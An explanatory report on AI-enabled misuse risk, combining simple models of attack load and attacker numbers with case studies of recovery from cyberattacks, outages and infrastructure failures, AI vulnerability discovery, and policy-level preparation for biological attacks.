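Raising attacks' chance of success from 3 to 3.6 percent triples the time a victim waits to start recovering. Losses mount during that wait, so the same attack does much more damage in a busy year than in a quiet one. To limit these losses, a society needs spare capacity that will look wasteful most of the time.

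Doubling any one of the number of users, the share who try, the chance of success or the repair time has the same effect on the load. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) splits cybercrime risk in a similar way, into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage. Across the nine kinds of attack it models, none of these four factors consistently explains most of the increase in risk from AI. A developer who tests only whether a model makes attacks more likely to succeed could therefore miss much of the increase.

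These results are tentative, and Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Most of their estimates of what AI adds came from a language model simulating cybersecurity experts. Nine human experts assessed one of the scenarios, a ransomware attack on small firms, and their estimates of how much AI would increase the total risk were much higher than the language model's. The experts disagreed far more about quantities such as the number of attackers than about the chance that a given step would succeed. Data on attackers and their attempts are scarce because criminals don't publish their failures and many victims don't disclose attacks.

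### Copycats, shared flaws, arrests and better defences

The simple model treats each attack as independent, but one attack can inspire another. If each successful attack leads on average to r further successful attacks, the expected total is the original number divided by (1 − r). When r is a half, one original attack a year becomes two. When r is three-quarters, it becomes four, enough to use the whole response capacity in the example. If r reaches 1, the number keeps growing until would-be imitators run out or something stops them. Bostrom expects imitation after a nuclear attack of the "easy nukes" kind, because everyone would then know that such an attack was possible. No one knows how large r would be for AI misuse, but the continued spread of ARTEX after its creator withdrew shows that a method can keep spreading without the person who introduced it.

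Attacks can also arrive together because the victims share a weakness. Suppose that instead of one attack a year, ten come at once every ten years, when someone finds a flaw in a program that ten hospitals use. The last hospital in the queue would wait 27 months before anyone started repairs, even though the average load is still a quarter. BabidiGhost hijacked more than a thousand servers by attacking a single program that they all ran. A shared flaw is even worse if it affects recovery tools, as when attackers compromised ConnectWise's backup service and used it to try to reach its customers.

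Arrests prevent the most attacks when each attacker would otherwise strike many times. At the pace the Seoul extortion group allegedly reached with AI, an arrest one month earlier would have spared more than 30 organisations, compared with only two or three at its earlier pace. Arrests do little to stop someone who plans to attack only once, and the threat of arrest may not deter someone who expects to die. Bostrom concludes that for a destructive enough technology, deterrence would fail even if every attacker were certain to be caught.

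Defences may also improve after each attack. Suppose attacks again start at ten a year, and defenders learn enough from each one to cut the chance of success by 5 percent. After 18 attacks, or about three years, attacks come slowly enough for responders to keep up, with six or seven still awaiting repair. If defenders cut the chance by only 1 percent each time, reaching that point takes about 90 attacks and 15 years, and the backlog grows to more than 30. A society that learns quickly can therefore get through a bad period, provided that no single attack is ruinous.

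What people learn from one attack may also not help them against the next. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, points out that each new biological attack might need its own defence. If there were a million possible attacks and each took a year to counter, people could remain vulnerable for a million years. He adds that a defence, once invented, must also be manufactured, perhaps in billions of doses, and that officials must decide to use it before the disease takes hold.

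### When the first success is the last

Repair capacity is irrelevant if one success is enough to end civilisation. The only question then is how long it will be before somebody succeeds. If E people have the means and each has a probability P of using them in a given year, Sotos gives the chance of surviving y years as:

(1 − P)^(E × y)

If each of E people or organisations has a small annual chance P of creating a civilisation-ending plague, civilisation's median survival time is about 0.7/(E × P) years. About 180,000 people wrote at least five scientific articles on genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015. *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) uses this count for E and one in a million for P, which gives a median survival time of 3.8 years. With only 2,755 people or organisations and the same P, it would be 251 years.

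The shorter figure rests on very pessimistic assumptions. Nobody has measured P. The value of E assumes that someone discovers a genetic technique capable of ending civilisation, and that everyone who has written five papers in the field could use it, make enough of the agent and release it successfully. Together the two numbers imply about a 17 percent chance each year that someone ends civilisation. The biosecurity experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute gave a median of 0.3 percent for a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths, a far smaller disaster. If they are roughly right about the present, either very few people have the means to end civilisation or far fewer than one in a million of those who do would try.

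Sotos also describes an earlier model, published by Cooper in 2013, in which people can recover from attacks. The population starts at 10 billion and grows by 2 percent a year. Each person has a 1 in 10 million chance each year of releasing a disease that kills, on average, half of everyone alive. The mean time to extinction is 8,000 years.

But life during those 8,000 years would be grim. A population that grows by 2 percent a year doubles in about 35 years, so it can hold steady only if attacks that halve it come about 35 years apart. At the given attack rate, that happens when roughly 290,000 people are left in the world, so civilisation would survive mainly because so few people remained to attack it.

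### Is destruction getting easier?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 blog post about Bostrom's paper, he notes that many people in technology expect individuals to do ever more damage with bombs, germs, planes, hacking and other means, but he had not seen a data series showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone can't kill more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who found no strong trend in the damage small actors can do. Sandberg looked at an index of how deadly weapons are in theory. It rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but nuclear weapons were about as deadly per dollar as the AK-47 rifle, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

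Kelly's version goes too far. In 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot killed 149 other people by flying an airliner into a mountain. That was impossible before aircraft, although an arsonist in a crowded wooden city might have killed as many. Hanson's more careful version is harder to answer. The recent cybercrimes suggest that one attacker can reach more victims than before, but they cover only a few months, and he asked for a data series. None of them affected nearly as large a share of the internet as the Morris worm did in 1988. Even a clear upward trend in thefts would not prove a similar trend in deaths.

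Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, gives a reason to take little comfort from the missing trend. Some of the worst weapons come from new understanding that few people foresaw. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and considered himself an expert in explosives, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off. No one could have told from a graph of bombs' power up to 1944 that he was wrong.

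Nielsen uses the phrase "recipes for ruin" for simple and cheap instructions that could cause a catastrophe. He argues that we can't rule them out just because nature and human accident haven't produced one, since chance explores only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while someone who understands the subject can search directly for the dangerous ones. His argument shows that such recipes could exist, but not how likely that is.

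He contrasts Bostrom's view with a "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain abilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as weak as they are now. Many positions lie between the two. Nobody can test either hypothesis in the usual way, because both concern every technology that people might one day invent.

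Nielsen's more useful point in practice is that a technology is dangerous only in relation to its surroundings. Fire kills fewer people where there are fire-resistant materials, firefighters and building rules. Similarly, damage from a computer attack that takes three months to repair in one country might take a week in another with better backups. The load in the repair model would then be about one-thirteenth as large, even with the same attackers and tools.

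Hanson also worries that extreme scenarios make for bad policy, since it is hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an unlikely one that calls for less. His concern is reasonable for some of Bostrom's conclusions, especially his argument for a mass surveillance capacity. It applies less to planning for repeated attacks, because ten repairable attacks a year would overwhelm the responders in the example.

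### How many people want mass destruction?

The share of people who would try is the most uncertain number in all these models. Torres (2016), in *Who would destroy the world?*, found "surprisingly little discussion" of who would destroy the world if they had the means. There still seems to be no good survey or count. Bostrom considers it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to a group that no punishment would deter. That would be over 8,000 people worldwide, but he gives no data for his estimate.

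Airline pilots allow a crude check, since each is regularly able to kill a hundred people or more. Investigators have blamed pilots for deliberately crashing several airliners since 1980. If there were six such crashes in 40 years and an average of 200,000 working airline pilots (both figures are rough), about one pilot in 1.3 million did this in a given year. So one in a million a year is not an absurd guess for people who already have the means. But airlines screen their pilots, and most of those who crashed their planes probably wanted above all to kill themselves. Pilots can also act within minutes, whereas someone who needs a year to prepare an attack has much longer to lose interest or get caught.

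Not everyone who wants to kill a large number of people wants to kill everyone. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, also by Torres, separates four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a catastrophic war and causing human extinction. A group that hopes to rule after a war has a strong reason not to release a disease that could kill its own members. Counting everyone who seeks mass casualties would therefore overstate the number who would use a self-spreading weapon. Many more people would commit cybercrime, because people attack computers for money, politics or curiosity. Bostrom accepts that far fewer would use a nuclear weapon.

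Biological attacks have so far been rare and have killed few people. One explanation is that hardly anyone has both the motive and the competence. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the rarity mostly to technical limits and argues that many people would try if the weapons were easier to get. Aum Shinrikyo had the motive and failed in its biological attacks, which fits this view. But one sect isn't enough to estimate how many others would try, and either explanation could account for the rarity of attacks.

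The two explanations have different implications for AI, because AI can supply some of the missing competence but not the motive. *Who Should We Fear More* (Sandberg and Nelson, 2020) models how competence affects who succeeds, treating a biological attack as a chain of steps and comparing a few powerful actors with many weak ones. In an example with invented numbers, ten powerful groups each have a 90 percent chance of completing any step, and 10,000 weak actors each have a 30 percent chance. If they all attempt a ten-step attack, about 3.5 powerful groups and 0.06 weak actors would succeed on average. If the attack takes only five steps, about six powerful groups and 24 weak actors would succeed.

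While an attack remains long and difficult, the most likely attacker is a state or a well-equipped organisation. Al Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes Rebecca Hersman and Cassidy Nelson, who think that AI companies focus too much on a lone terrorist with a virus and neglect states and terrorist groups. That criticism is fair while many steps remain hard. It would weaken if AI removed or automated several of them, and the change could be abrupt. In the example, weak actors become about 400 times as likely to succeed when the number of steps falls from ten to five.

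Reducing the number of people who want to attack would help more with some harms than with others. In the repair model, halving that number halves the load. For a technology that might be ruinous, Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one willing attacker or many thousands. If the number required could lie anywhere across three to six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only when the number required falls between the old total and the new one, which is a small part of that range. He makes an exception for the first few years of a new technology, when perhaps only the staff of certain laboratories can use it. Screening a few thousand employees is feasible and could allow time to prepare other defences.

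## Preparing to recover from cyberattacks

A hospital preparing for a cyberattack has to guess how long it might go without its computers. The National's *How are hospitals preparing for increased cyber attacks and power cuts?* (2026) cites a count of more than 65 cyberattacks that disrupted patient care between January 2022 and September 2026. Five of them, or nearly 8 percent, caused outages that lasted more than a month, so a hospital that can work from paper records for only three days is taking a considerable risk.

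The recovery steps are much the same whether or not the attacker used AI, though AI can leave less time to carry them out.

### Containing the attack

Suppose a criminal breaks into a group of five hospitals with 5,000 computers. The most useful preparation is to have divided the network long before, so that an infection in one part can't easily reach the others. If every computer can connect to every other, one infected laptop endangers all 5,000. If engineers have divided the network into 50 zones of equal size, it at first endangers only 100. Separation is inconvenient, because a radiologist may have to log in again to see scans from another site. It usually fails because somebody made an exception to save time, such as an administrator's account that works in every zone.

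Next, someone has to notice the intruder. If detection software examines a million events a day and wrongly flags 1 in 10,000, it raises 100 false alarms a day. Checking each for five minutes takes one person more than eight hours. A less sensitive setting reduces this work but may miss a careful intruder. Another common failure is that the software correctly raises an alarm at night, but nobody reads it until morning.

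The hospitals then have to isolate the infected machines, or the whole network if they don't know which machines are infected. Disconnecting everything may force them to send ambulances elsewhere, so managers are tempted to wait for more information. If the attack reaches 50 more computers every minute, a 40-minute wait lets it reach another 2,000. Managers can save time by deciding in advance who may order a disconnection at night, and on what evidence. They should also check which other services a disconnection would stop. Many hospitals run their telephones over the same network, so disconnecting it may leave staff unable to call one another.

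When a hospital's computers are down, staff work by hand. They need printed lists of patients' medicines, paper forms and some practice, since many younger nurses and doctors have never worked without a computer. Even small hospitals can do this for a while. In October 2026, Community Medical Center in Falls City, Nebraska, switched to paper while it replaced its computers and network. It kept its emergency room open but diverted critical patients, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026).

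Working by hand also creates a backlog. A hospital that runs at 60 percent of normal capacity for ten days postpones four days' worth of work. If it can then run at 110 percent, clearing the backlog takes another 40 days. Patients waiting for an operation may therefore face delays for 50 days, five times as long as the computer outage.

### Restoring and reconnecting

Engineers can rebuild the lost systems from backups if the attacker hasn't destroyed those too. They can protect a backup by keeping it offline, or by using storage that nobody, not even an administrator, can alter for a fixed period. Organizations usually make offline copies less often, so a hospital that makes one every Sunday could lose almost a week of records.

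An untested backup may be incomplete or take far too long to restore. Copying 500 terabytes over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection takes at least 4.6 days. Engineers also have to restore systems in the right order. The system that checks passwords normally comes first, because staff can't log in to anything else without it.

Paying a ransom is a poor substitute for a backup. The Hacker News' *Weekly Recap* (2026) describes GigaWiper, a malicious program that can look like ransomware but never saves the key needed to unlock the files, so victims could pay and still get nothing back. Backups restore only data, not physical goods. The National reports that in mid-October hackers raised the temperatures in more than 700 French supermarkets, destroying tonnes of food. A similar attack could spoil a hospital's blood and vaccines.

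A recent backup may also contain whatever the intruder left behind. Tux Machines' *Security Leftovers* (2026) lists a report of an intruder who had access for six weeks before anyone noticed. Restoring last week's backup could let such an intruder back in, while restoring one from two months ago would lose two months of records. Engineers can often avoid this choice by installing fresh copies of the programs and restoring only the data, though this takes longer.

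Someone has to check restored systems before an organization reopens. One banking consultant, quoted in Khaleej Times' *AI cyberattacks threaten global banking networks with unprecedented fraud* (2026), would require a bank to establish that its records are reliable, that the intruder no longer has access and that reopening won't expose customers to another loss. A regional bank could compare its balances with records held by card networks and other banks. Checking prolongs the closure, so managers may be tempted to reopen as soon as the systems are running again.

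The last step is to reconnect a few systems at a time and watch for signs of the intruder. Other organisations also have to agree to reconnect, since a laboratory or payment processor won't want to connect to a network that might still be infected. If the intruder came in through a supplier, reconnecting to that supplier too early could restart the attack.

### NotPetya, Change Healthcare and CrowdStrike

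Three large disruptions show how these steps can go wrong. The losses in the table are estimates that cover different groups of victims, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Event | Recovery time | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Ten days for the shipping company Maersk to rebuild most of its network | $250 million to $300 million for Maersk; about $10 billion worldwide |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About two weeks for most pharmacy claims; about nine months for the full claims service | About $3.1 billion in 2024 for its owner, UnitedHealth |
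| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | Six days until 97 percent of affected computers were back online | $5.4 billion for the largest American companies, excluding Microsoft |

NotPetya was a self-spreading program that made computers unusable. Western governments blamed Russian military intelligence, so it was not the work of a misuse actor as defined here. The attackers hid it in an update to Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread from there to companies around the world. Maersk kept copies of its login system on about 150 servers. Each served as a backup for the others, but NotPetya could reach nearly all of them and wiped them together. According to Andy Greenberg's 2018 account in *WIRED*, one copy survived in Ghana because a power cut had taken that server offline. Maersk's recovery therefore depended on luck. Its employees still shipped about 80 percent of the normal volume by working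 largely by hand.

Change Healthcare passes claims between American insurers and the hospitals, clinics and pharmacies they pay. Criminals used a stolen password to enter through a remote-access system that did not require a second proof of identity, and encrypted the company's files nine days later. UnitedHealth's chief executive told senators that the attack had also locked the backups. The company paid a ransom of $22 million, but a second group later demanded more money for the same data.

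Most of the hospitals that suffered had done nothing wrong. In an American Hospital Association survey of nearly 1,000 hospitals, 74 percent reported direct effects on patient care and 94 percent reported financial effects. Even a hospital with perfect backups of its own would have struggled to get paid. It could have arranged beforehand for a second company to process its claims, but it would have had to pay for a service it rarely used.

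In July 2024, the security software company CrowdStrike accidentally sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed before they could download the correction, so technicians had to repair them one at a time. If each repair took 15 minutes (an invented figure), the total would be about 2.1 million hours, or roughly 1,000 years of full-time work. Even a simple repair can be slow when everyone needs it at once. A company can catch such a fault by updating a small group of computers first, so updating every computer immediately isn't always the safest policy.

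### Two recoveries in late 2026

The University of New Mexico's hospitals recovered much faster. They detected an intruder at around 11.30 a.m. on Monday 26 October, and about 40 minutes later managers told healthcare staff to shut down and unplug their computers (Help Net Security, *Cyberattack disrupts University of New Mexico hospitals, extortion group claims attack*, 2026). The hospitals diverted ambulances for about two hours and cancelled outpatient surgery for the rest of the day (Greig, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*, 2026). They began restoring systems in phases at 2.30 p.m., and clinics resumed appointments the next day (Infosecurity Magazine, *Cyber Incident Forces UNM Health to Cancel Surgeries, Divert Ambulance*). By Wednesday, the university said that all its health facilities were fully functional and that it had paid no ransom.

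The disruption was still serious. The university runs New Mexico's only top-level trauma centre, so for a time the state had no emergency department able to treat the most severe injuries. NDTV's *US Hospital Network Closes Clinics, Diverts Ambulances After Cyberattack* reports that neighbouring hospitals took some of the university's patients. That would have been much harder if the attackers had hit those hospitals on the same day. The university's clinics handle about 900,000 visits a year, or around 3,600 each working day, so half a day's closure probably cancelled well over 1,000 appointments.

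It is hard to tell how much the hospitals' preparation helped. The attack was unusually easy to detect because the attackers played a synthetic voice message on employees' computers. They claimed to have compromised 36,000 machines, but nobody had confirmed this, and it was unclear whether they had encrypted anything. A hospital whose files are intact can reopen much sooner than one that has to rebuild them. The synthetic voice is not evidence that AI helped the attackers break in.

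The French bank BRED's response to a cyberattack is an example of careful isolation. After detecting the attack on 1 December, the bank closed its website and app and suspended online transfers. Card payments, salaries and scheduled direct debits continued, according to Clubic's *Identité et IBAN de clients volés lors d'une cyberattaque contre la BRED*. The bank began restoring online access in stages on 3 December. It had found no fraudulent transactions, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *French bank hit by cyberattack* (2026).

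During the closure, small businesses couldn't use the app to pay their suppliers, and some customers complained that nobody would tell them when the service would return. Another French bank, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, had lost nearly €100 million to fraudulent transfers a month earlier. BRED rejected any comparison between the two attacks, so Arkéa's loss doesn't show that BRED's closure prevented a similar one. But a bank that detects an intruder can't know at first whether the intruder is about to move money, and ruling that out is worth two days without online transfers.

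The attackers had still taken personal details of less than 3 percent of BRED's customers. The bank refused to discuss the attack's origin while investigations continued, so there is no basis for calling it an AI attack.

### Outages that were not attacks

So many systems failed in the autumn of 2026 that people began to suspect a common cause. On 12 November, a Microsoft outage disrupted email and other services for nearly a day. The next day, the Federal Aviation Administration stopped departures across the United States for almost five hours. Posts on social media claimed that hackers would empty bank accounts and shut down the internet on 17 November.

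The official accounts point to ordinary technical faults. Microsoft blamed a software fault dating from July, extra traffic from its Teams service and a temporary shortage of server capacity. It found no evidence of an attack or AI interference, according to UA.News' *Widespread Disruptions in the U.S. and the “Cyberapocalypse” on November 17* (2026). The FAA found that excessive traffic had overwhelmed older network equipment, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*. The FAA's administrator said investigators had seen nothing malicious or related to AI. They were still trying to establish whether a contractor had installed a router badly or the router itself was faulty.

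Other failures had similar explanations. Kommersant's *Масштабные технические сбои в мире осенью 2026 года* (2026) lists a software error in British air traffic control in September, a Google Cloud outage in October attributed to a power failure, and a data-centre fault in Japan in November that affected 128 financial institutions. More than a dozen hospitals in the Mass General Brigham network in Massachusetts used paper forms for most of a day in October. Their managers had not found the cause but said it was not a cyberattack (WHDH's *Mass General Brigham dealing with network outage* (2026)).

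Planners can still learn about attacks from these accidents, which show how many organisations depend on the same supplier. The Microsoft outage affected banks, courts and government offices in 74 countries. Organisations that ran Microsoft's software on their own servers had less trouble, according to UA.News' *Microsoft names cause of global service outage*. But Microsoft can afford far better security than most hospitals can, so not every hospital should run its own servers. A small hospital that moves to a large provider probably becomes less likely to suffer an attack, but more likely to lose its systems at the same time as its neighbours.

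Recovering from an attack would also be harder than recovering from the accidents, because an intruder may try to stop engineers from making repairs, and may have stolen their passwords and be reading their messages.

### Power and water

When a whole electricity grid shuts down, most power stations can't restart on their own because they need electricity to run their pumps, fans and control systems. Operators therefore begin a "black start" with the few stations that can start alone, such as hydroelectric dams or plants with diesel generators. They use these to power nearby lines and start other stations, then reconnect customers a few at a time.

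Operators have to keep supply and demand in balance throughout the restart. If a restarted station can produce 100 megawatts and operators connect a district that needs 120, the station will probably trip and they will have to begin again. The district may also need more power than usual, because every fridge and heater switches on at once after a long outage.

Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power in April 2025. Investigators traced the failure to problems with voltage control rather than a cyberattack. Spain restored its transmission network in about 15 and a half hours, with help from connections to France and Morocco. That is a good result, but Spain's operators had working equipment and control of it, and a cyberattack could take away either.

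If an attacker disables remote control, crews can sometimes operate the equipment by hand. In December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations and restored power within about six hours, although some control systems did not work properly for months. Manual recovery depends on having enough trained people, and a utility that has automated its substations to save money may no longer employ enough. If 50 substations each need half an hour of work, five crews would take five hours, while two would take twelve and a half.

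Physical damage takes much longer to repair. Large transformers can weigh hundreds of tonnes, and manufacturers build many of them to order. In the mid-2020s, buyers often waited two years or more for one. Utilities can keep and share spares, and agreeing on standard designs would make transformers easier to replace. A spare may cost millions and sit unused for decades, so few companies will buy enough to recover from an attack on many sites at once.

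Water utilities have slightly more time, because towns often store water in tanks that can supply customers for hours without pumping. They can also operate equipment manually. In 2023, hackers interfered with a device that regulated water pressure near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, but staff switched to manual control and the drinking water remained safe. Utilities can also protect their customers by separating office computers from the equipment that runs the pumps. After an Iranian group attacked a California water company in 2026, the company said the attackers had not breached its control systems.

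Separation protects the water or power supply but doesn't keep the rest of the business running. In October, an intrusion disrupted billing and telephones at a Colorado electric cooperative (Topping, *Network intrusion disrupts Sangre de Cristo Electric Association services in Colorado*, 2026). In the same month, a suspected attack on one billing company disrupted payments to utilities in several states, and some customers paid by cash or cheque instead (Topping, *Suspected cyber incident at CUSI disrupts utility bill payments*, 2026).

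Recovery plans can also fail when restarting one network depends on another that is down. Lebanon had a nationwide blackout on 28 October 2026, which the state electricity company blamed on a communications fault at the telephone exchanges that serve its control centre. Without telephones, staff took longer to restart the grid, according to Lebanon24's *هذا سبب الإنقطاع العام للتيار الكهربائيّ* (2026). They restored normal power that night.

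A longer blackout could disable the services needed to recover from it. Telephone exchanges have batteries, but these may last only about eight hours. If operators need 15 hours to restart the grid and rely on ordinary telephones to coordinate the work, they will lose contact about halfway through. Radios and satellite phones are a cheap way to prevent this, provided that operators buy them beforehand and practise with them. Water pumps and hospital generators also need fuel, and deliveries depend on petrol stations and payment systems that need electricity.

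### Finding flaws and repairing them

Good recovery limits the damage from each attack, but people could also use AI to fix the flaws that attackers exploit. The best-known attempt is Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026. It gave companies such as Apple, Amazon, Cisco and Microsoft access to a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model so that they could find flaws before attackers did.

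The model has found flaws far faster than people have fixed them. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 26,153 findings by early September, of which developers had fixed 202. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports that by 2 November the project's findings had risen by nearly 12,000, to 37,966, and its public fixes by 15, to 217.

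The figure of more than 37,000 unrepaired flaws probably overstates the number that attackers can exploit, because some findings will turn out to be false, duplicated or trivial, and developers may fix flaws without saying so. Garrity also works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. But his September analysis shows that most of the delay was in checking the findings. Only about 10 percent of them had reached Anthropic's public ledger, and developers had fixed about 7 percent of those. People have to check each finding before they send it to the developer, and the model produces findings much faster than people can check them.

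Repair goes much better when the organisation that finds the flaws also controls the software. Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser before release, according to Help Net Security's *May 2026 Patch Tuesday forecast* (2026). Microsoft researchers used AI to find 266 previously unknown flaws, and Khaleej Times reports that all of them now have fixes. The obstacle for Glasswing is therefore probably that many of the flaws AI discovers are in software whose developers have little time or money, not that the discoveries are useless.

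Users also have to install a repair after it is published. In October 2026, this process went badly for PHP, a programming language that reportedly runs on around 70 percent of websites. Two security teams using AI found critical flaws in it. Sundararajan's *Black October* explains that researchers had suspected since 2004 that such an attack was possible but had never made one work. Somebody leaked the details before a repair was ready, and volunteers did much of the work of producing one. The first repair did not cover older versions of PHP. The head of Cloudflare, which protects websites, said attempted attacks eventually rose from thousands to millions. International Business Times UK's *'Black October' Alert* reports that some government agencies took their sites offline while they assessed the danger.

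A simple model shows why slow installation matters so much. Suppose half of the remaining vulnerable organisations install a repair every h days. The share still exposed after t days is then:

Share exposed = (1/2)^(t/h)

If h is 30 days and attackers need 30 days to work out how to exploit a flaw, they find half of the organisations exposed. If AI lets them do it in one day, they find 98 percent exposed. If defenders then become ten times faster, so that h falls to three days, those attackers still find 79 percent exposed, which is more than before either side sped up.

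Organisations can't simply install every security update as soon as it is released. Microsoft's April 2026 update could make some servers restart repeatedly, including servers that control logins. The company issued a fix within days, but a hospital that had installed the update immediately might have locked out its own staff. The number of fixes is also growing. Oracle, for example, moved from quarterly to monthly security updates.

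### Whether AI favours defenders

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make the defenders' case in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They point out that automated tools have for years found software flaws on a scale people can't match. One kind, called a fuzzer, feeds a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see which ones make it fail. Anyone, including criminals, could download these tools, yet they came to be used mainly for defence. Defenders had better access to the systems they were testing, and the cyberdefence industry paid for much of the tools' development. OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service for open-source software, had helped developers find and fix more than 10,000 security flaws by 2023.

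This is a strong precedent, but AI may differ from fuzzers in two ways. First, it can find flaws that they miss. Sundararajan reports that Anthropic's researchers used formal verification, which mathematically proves that a program does what it should, and found bugs that had survived trillions of test runs. Second, AI agents can carry out much of the attack that follows. A criminal can use a fuzzer to find out that a program crashes, but must still break into companies and sort through the stolen files by other means. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves note that the earlier transition was painful, when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites.

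They also accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk. These organisations often can't update quickly even when a fix exists. A hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner, and a utility may have to shut down part of a plant to update a controller. Some equipment is so old that nobody writes fixes for it any more. The routers in the FAA's November failure reportedly dated from between 2001 and 2006 (Iseminger, 2026, *FAA Ground Stop 2026 Cause*).

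AI probably favours defenders where a well-staffed developer can test software before release and update it automatically, as with a web browser. It probably favours attackers against old systems and small organisations, at least for the next few years. Defenders could do better in the long run as carefully tested software replaces old software, but a controller installed this year may still be running in the 2040s. Big Technology notes that AI-assisted attacks had not yet brought down a major institution, which is mildly reassuring about large banks but is little evidence that a rural hospital is safe.

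Finding more flaws will also not fix neglected security basics. In March 2023, 1,598 accounts at an Australian bank had the password "123456", and intruders got into about 257 of them.

Kapoor and Narayanan want AI-assisted testing extended to schools, hospitals and utilities. Testing alone might leave a small utility with a list of 500 flaws and one technician to repair them. At two repairs a day, the work would take 250 working days, or about a year, and new flaws would appear in the meantime. A government with limited money might do more good by paying for shared repair teams, replacement equipment and offline backups. Backups also help when an attacker uses a flaw that testing missed.

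## Preparing to contain a biological attack

Hospitals can rebuild their computers after a cyberattack, but deaths from disease are irreversible, so preparing for a biological attack means limiting how many people fall ill. How much preparation can limit illness depends mainly on whether the agent spreads from person to person.

If a biological agent doesn't spread from person to person, it can harm only the people who are directly exposed to it. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people, but Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* reports that 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics and that decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million. Nearly 1,500 people took antibiotics for each one infected because officials couldn't tell in time who was in danger. The harm stopped growing once officials had found the contaminated places, treated the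 people who had been there and cleaned up. A larger attack of this kind could still kill many people, especially if medicines ran short or arrived too late.

An agent that spreads between people has no such limit. Everyone who catches it can pass it on, so the toll depends on how quickly society responds.

### What a week's delay costs

The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people each infected person infects. If R is 2, ten people infect 20, who infect 40. If R is below 1, the outbreak shrinks. *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (Gopal, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2023) puts R at about 2.8 for the original COVID-19 virus before people took precautions. To stop such an outbreak, a society has to prevent more than 1 − 1/R of infections, or about 64 percent. It can do this by combining measures. Two measures that each prevent 40 percent of infections would together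 bring R down to about 1, while either alone would leave it at about 1.7.

How fast an outbreak grows depends on both R and how soon infected people pass the infection on, so planners also look at the doubling time. Suppose 100 people have just caught a new disease, and officials can begin countermeasures on either day 21 or day 28.

| Doubling time | Newly infected people on day 21 | Newly infected people on day 28 |
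|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 800 | 1,600 |
| 3.5 days | 6,400 | 25,600 |

The delay doubles the slower outbreak and quadruples the faster one. If the countermeasures cut R to 0.8, each newly infected person still leads to four more cases on average, because 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + … = 4. The week's delay therefore adds about 4,000 cases to the slower outbreak and 96,000 to the faster one.

### Fast pandemics and hidden ones

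Gopal and colleagues describe two kinds of pandemic that could bring down a society, and each requires different preparations.

A "Wildfire" pandemic is fast, visible and very lethal. Most people can stay at home, but only while others keep delivering food, water and power and enforcing the law. If too many of these essential workers die or refuse to work out of fear, households run out of supplies. People then leave home to find more, which spreads the disease further. Fear alone could start this process, so workers have to believe that their protection works.

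A "Stealth" pandemic spreads widely with few symptoms and causes severe illness or death years later, as untreated HIV does. By the time hospitals notice, most of the population may already carry the infection.

Neither has happened, and the idea that many deaths would lead to social collapse is conjecture. Gopal and colleagues estimate that COVID-19 killed about 0.25 percent of the world's population. Most essential workers kept working. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people without ending farming or government, though medieval villages depended much less on distant suppliers than modern cities do. Nobody knows how many workers would turn up during a pandemic far deadlier than COVID-19, and Gopal and colleagues list this as an open question.

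Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who co-wrote that paper, had already proposed a strategy in *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022). "Delay" means keeping dangerous knowledge and materials out of most people's hands for as long as possible. "Detect" means finding any new outbreak early, including one without obvious symptoms. "Defend" means preventing infection with equipment and safer buildings, without waiting for medicines. Delay is meant to gain time to build detection and defenses, since Esvelt doesn't expect it to last forever.

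Esvelt's most disputed proposal under "Delay" is an international ban on experiments that would show which viruses could cause new pandemics. Supporters of these experiments hope they will help prevent natural outbreaks. Esvelt replies that nature probably holds over 100 such viruses for every severe pandemic that occurs in a century, so any particular virus has less than a 1 percent chance of causing a natural pandemic in that time. If identifying a virus created a 1 percent chance each year that someone would release it, the expected number of releases would be one per century. On these figures, the research would cause about 100 deaths for each life it might save.

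This calculation depends heavily on the assumed 1 percent annual chance. If the true chance were 1 in 10,000 a year, the expected harm and benefit would be about equal. American policy has nonetheless moved towards Esvelt's view. In July 2026, the White House restricted research that makes pathogens more dangerous, along with some research abroad (Cobb, 2026, *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*).

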